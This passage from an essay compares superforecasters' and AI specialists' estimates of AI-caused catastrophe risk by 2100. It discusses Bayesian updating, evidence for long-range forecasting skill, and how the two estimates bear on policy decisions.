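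The third reason is sound, but it can't justify ignoring the panel, as Carlsmith recognises. If he would have raised his estimate after a high number from the panel, he has to lower it after a low one, by an amount that depends on what he expected. Suppose he thinks the danger is equally likely to be great or small. He expects the panel to give a low number 70% of the time if the danger is great, because the idea is unfamiliar, and 90% of the time if it is small. After a low number, his probability that the danger is great should fall from 50% to about 44%. A high number would have raised it to 75%.

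His first reason is easier to dispute, and he supplies much of the counterargument himself. Two forecasters can list the same considerations and differ only in how they weigh them. Choosing those weights may be what good forecasters do best, and it is hard to explain in an essay. Similarly, a doctor with an excellent record of diagnosis might write the same notes as a mediocre one, so comparing their notes wouldn't reveal who was better.

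The argument is stronger for a group's median forecast. In the tournament, medians were far more accurate than typical individuals. A median combines many people's judgments, so some of their errors cancel out, but nobody writes a rationale for it. Finding each of the panel's reviews unconvincing is therefore a poor test of whether the panel's combined forecast is informative.

There is also good evidence that superforecasters' accuracy isn't just luck. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. If they had earned the title through one lucky year in the American intelligence tournament, their accuracy should have fallen afterwards.

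It is harder to tell whether that skill carries over to long-range forecasts. In one Good Judgment comparison cited by Rosenberg and colleagues, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 looks ahead about 130 times as far. The longest-range evidence of skill they mention comes from a study of experts rather than superforecasters. Those experts still beat simple extrapolation from past rates on some questions over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years.

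Older predictions don't supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that they were often too vague for anyone to judge later whether they were right. The organisation commissioned a further study of long-range forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from.

Forecasters with similar records on short-range questions can evidently hold very different views of long-range risk, as the tournament's human participants did. The four leading AI models that FRI questioned put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at nearly six times the tournament superforecasters' figure. Short-range accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whose forecasts for 2100 deserve deference, since by that standard alone, models that match superforecasters would deserve about as much as the superforecasters do.

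Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that whether to trust superforecasters or AI specialists depends partly on how unusual the period is. In ordinary times, superforecasters' record on ordinary questions is a good reason to trust them. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, we have more reason to trust the specialists. The AI results since then support trusting the specialists on the pace of progress. They don't show that the specialists can also judge how governments would respond to a dangerous system, a kind of question more familiar to superforecasters.

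He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups. Some very worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join a long tournament. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and they would rather do something else. Each group may therefore be missing some of its most extreme members. Both groups may also be bad at judging small probabilities.

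*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* criticises the tournament's organisers for wanting to make their forecasts more relevant to policymakers before anyone has shown that such forecasts are accurate. That is a fair objection to presenting either number as established fact. But, as Karger points out, policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. He suggests trying a decision with each group's number to see whether the decision changes.

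Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk meets that threshold under the experts' estimate of 3%, because the risk falls by 0.3 points, but not under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, because it falls by only 0.04 points. A rule that removes half the risk meets the threshold under both estimates, so the people choosing it don't need to decide which group to trust.
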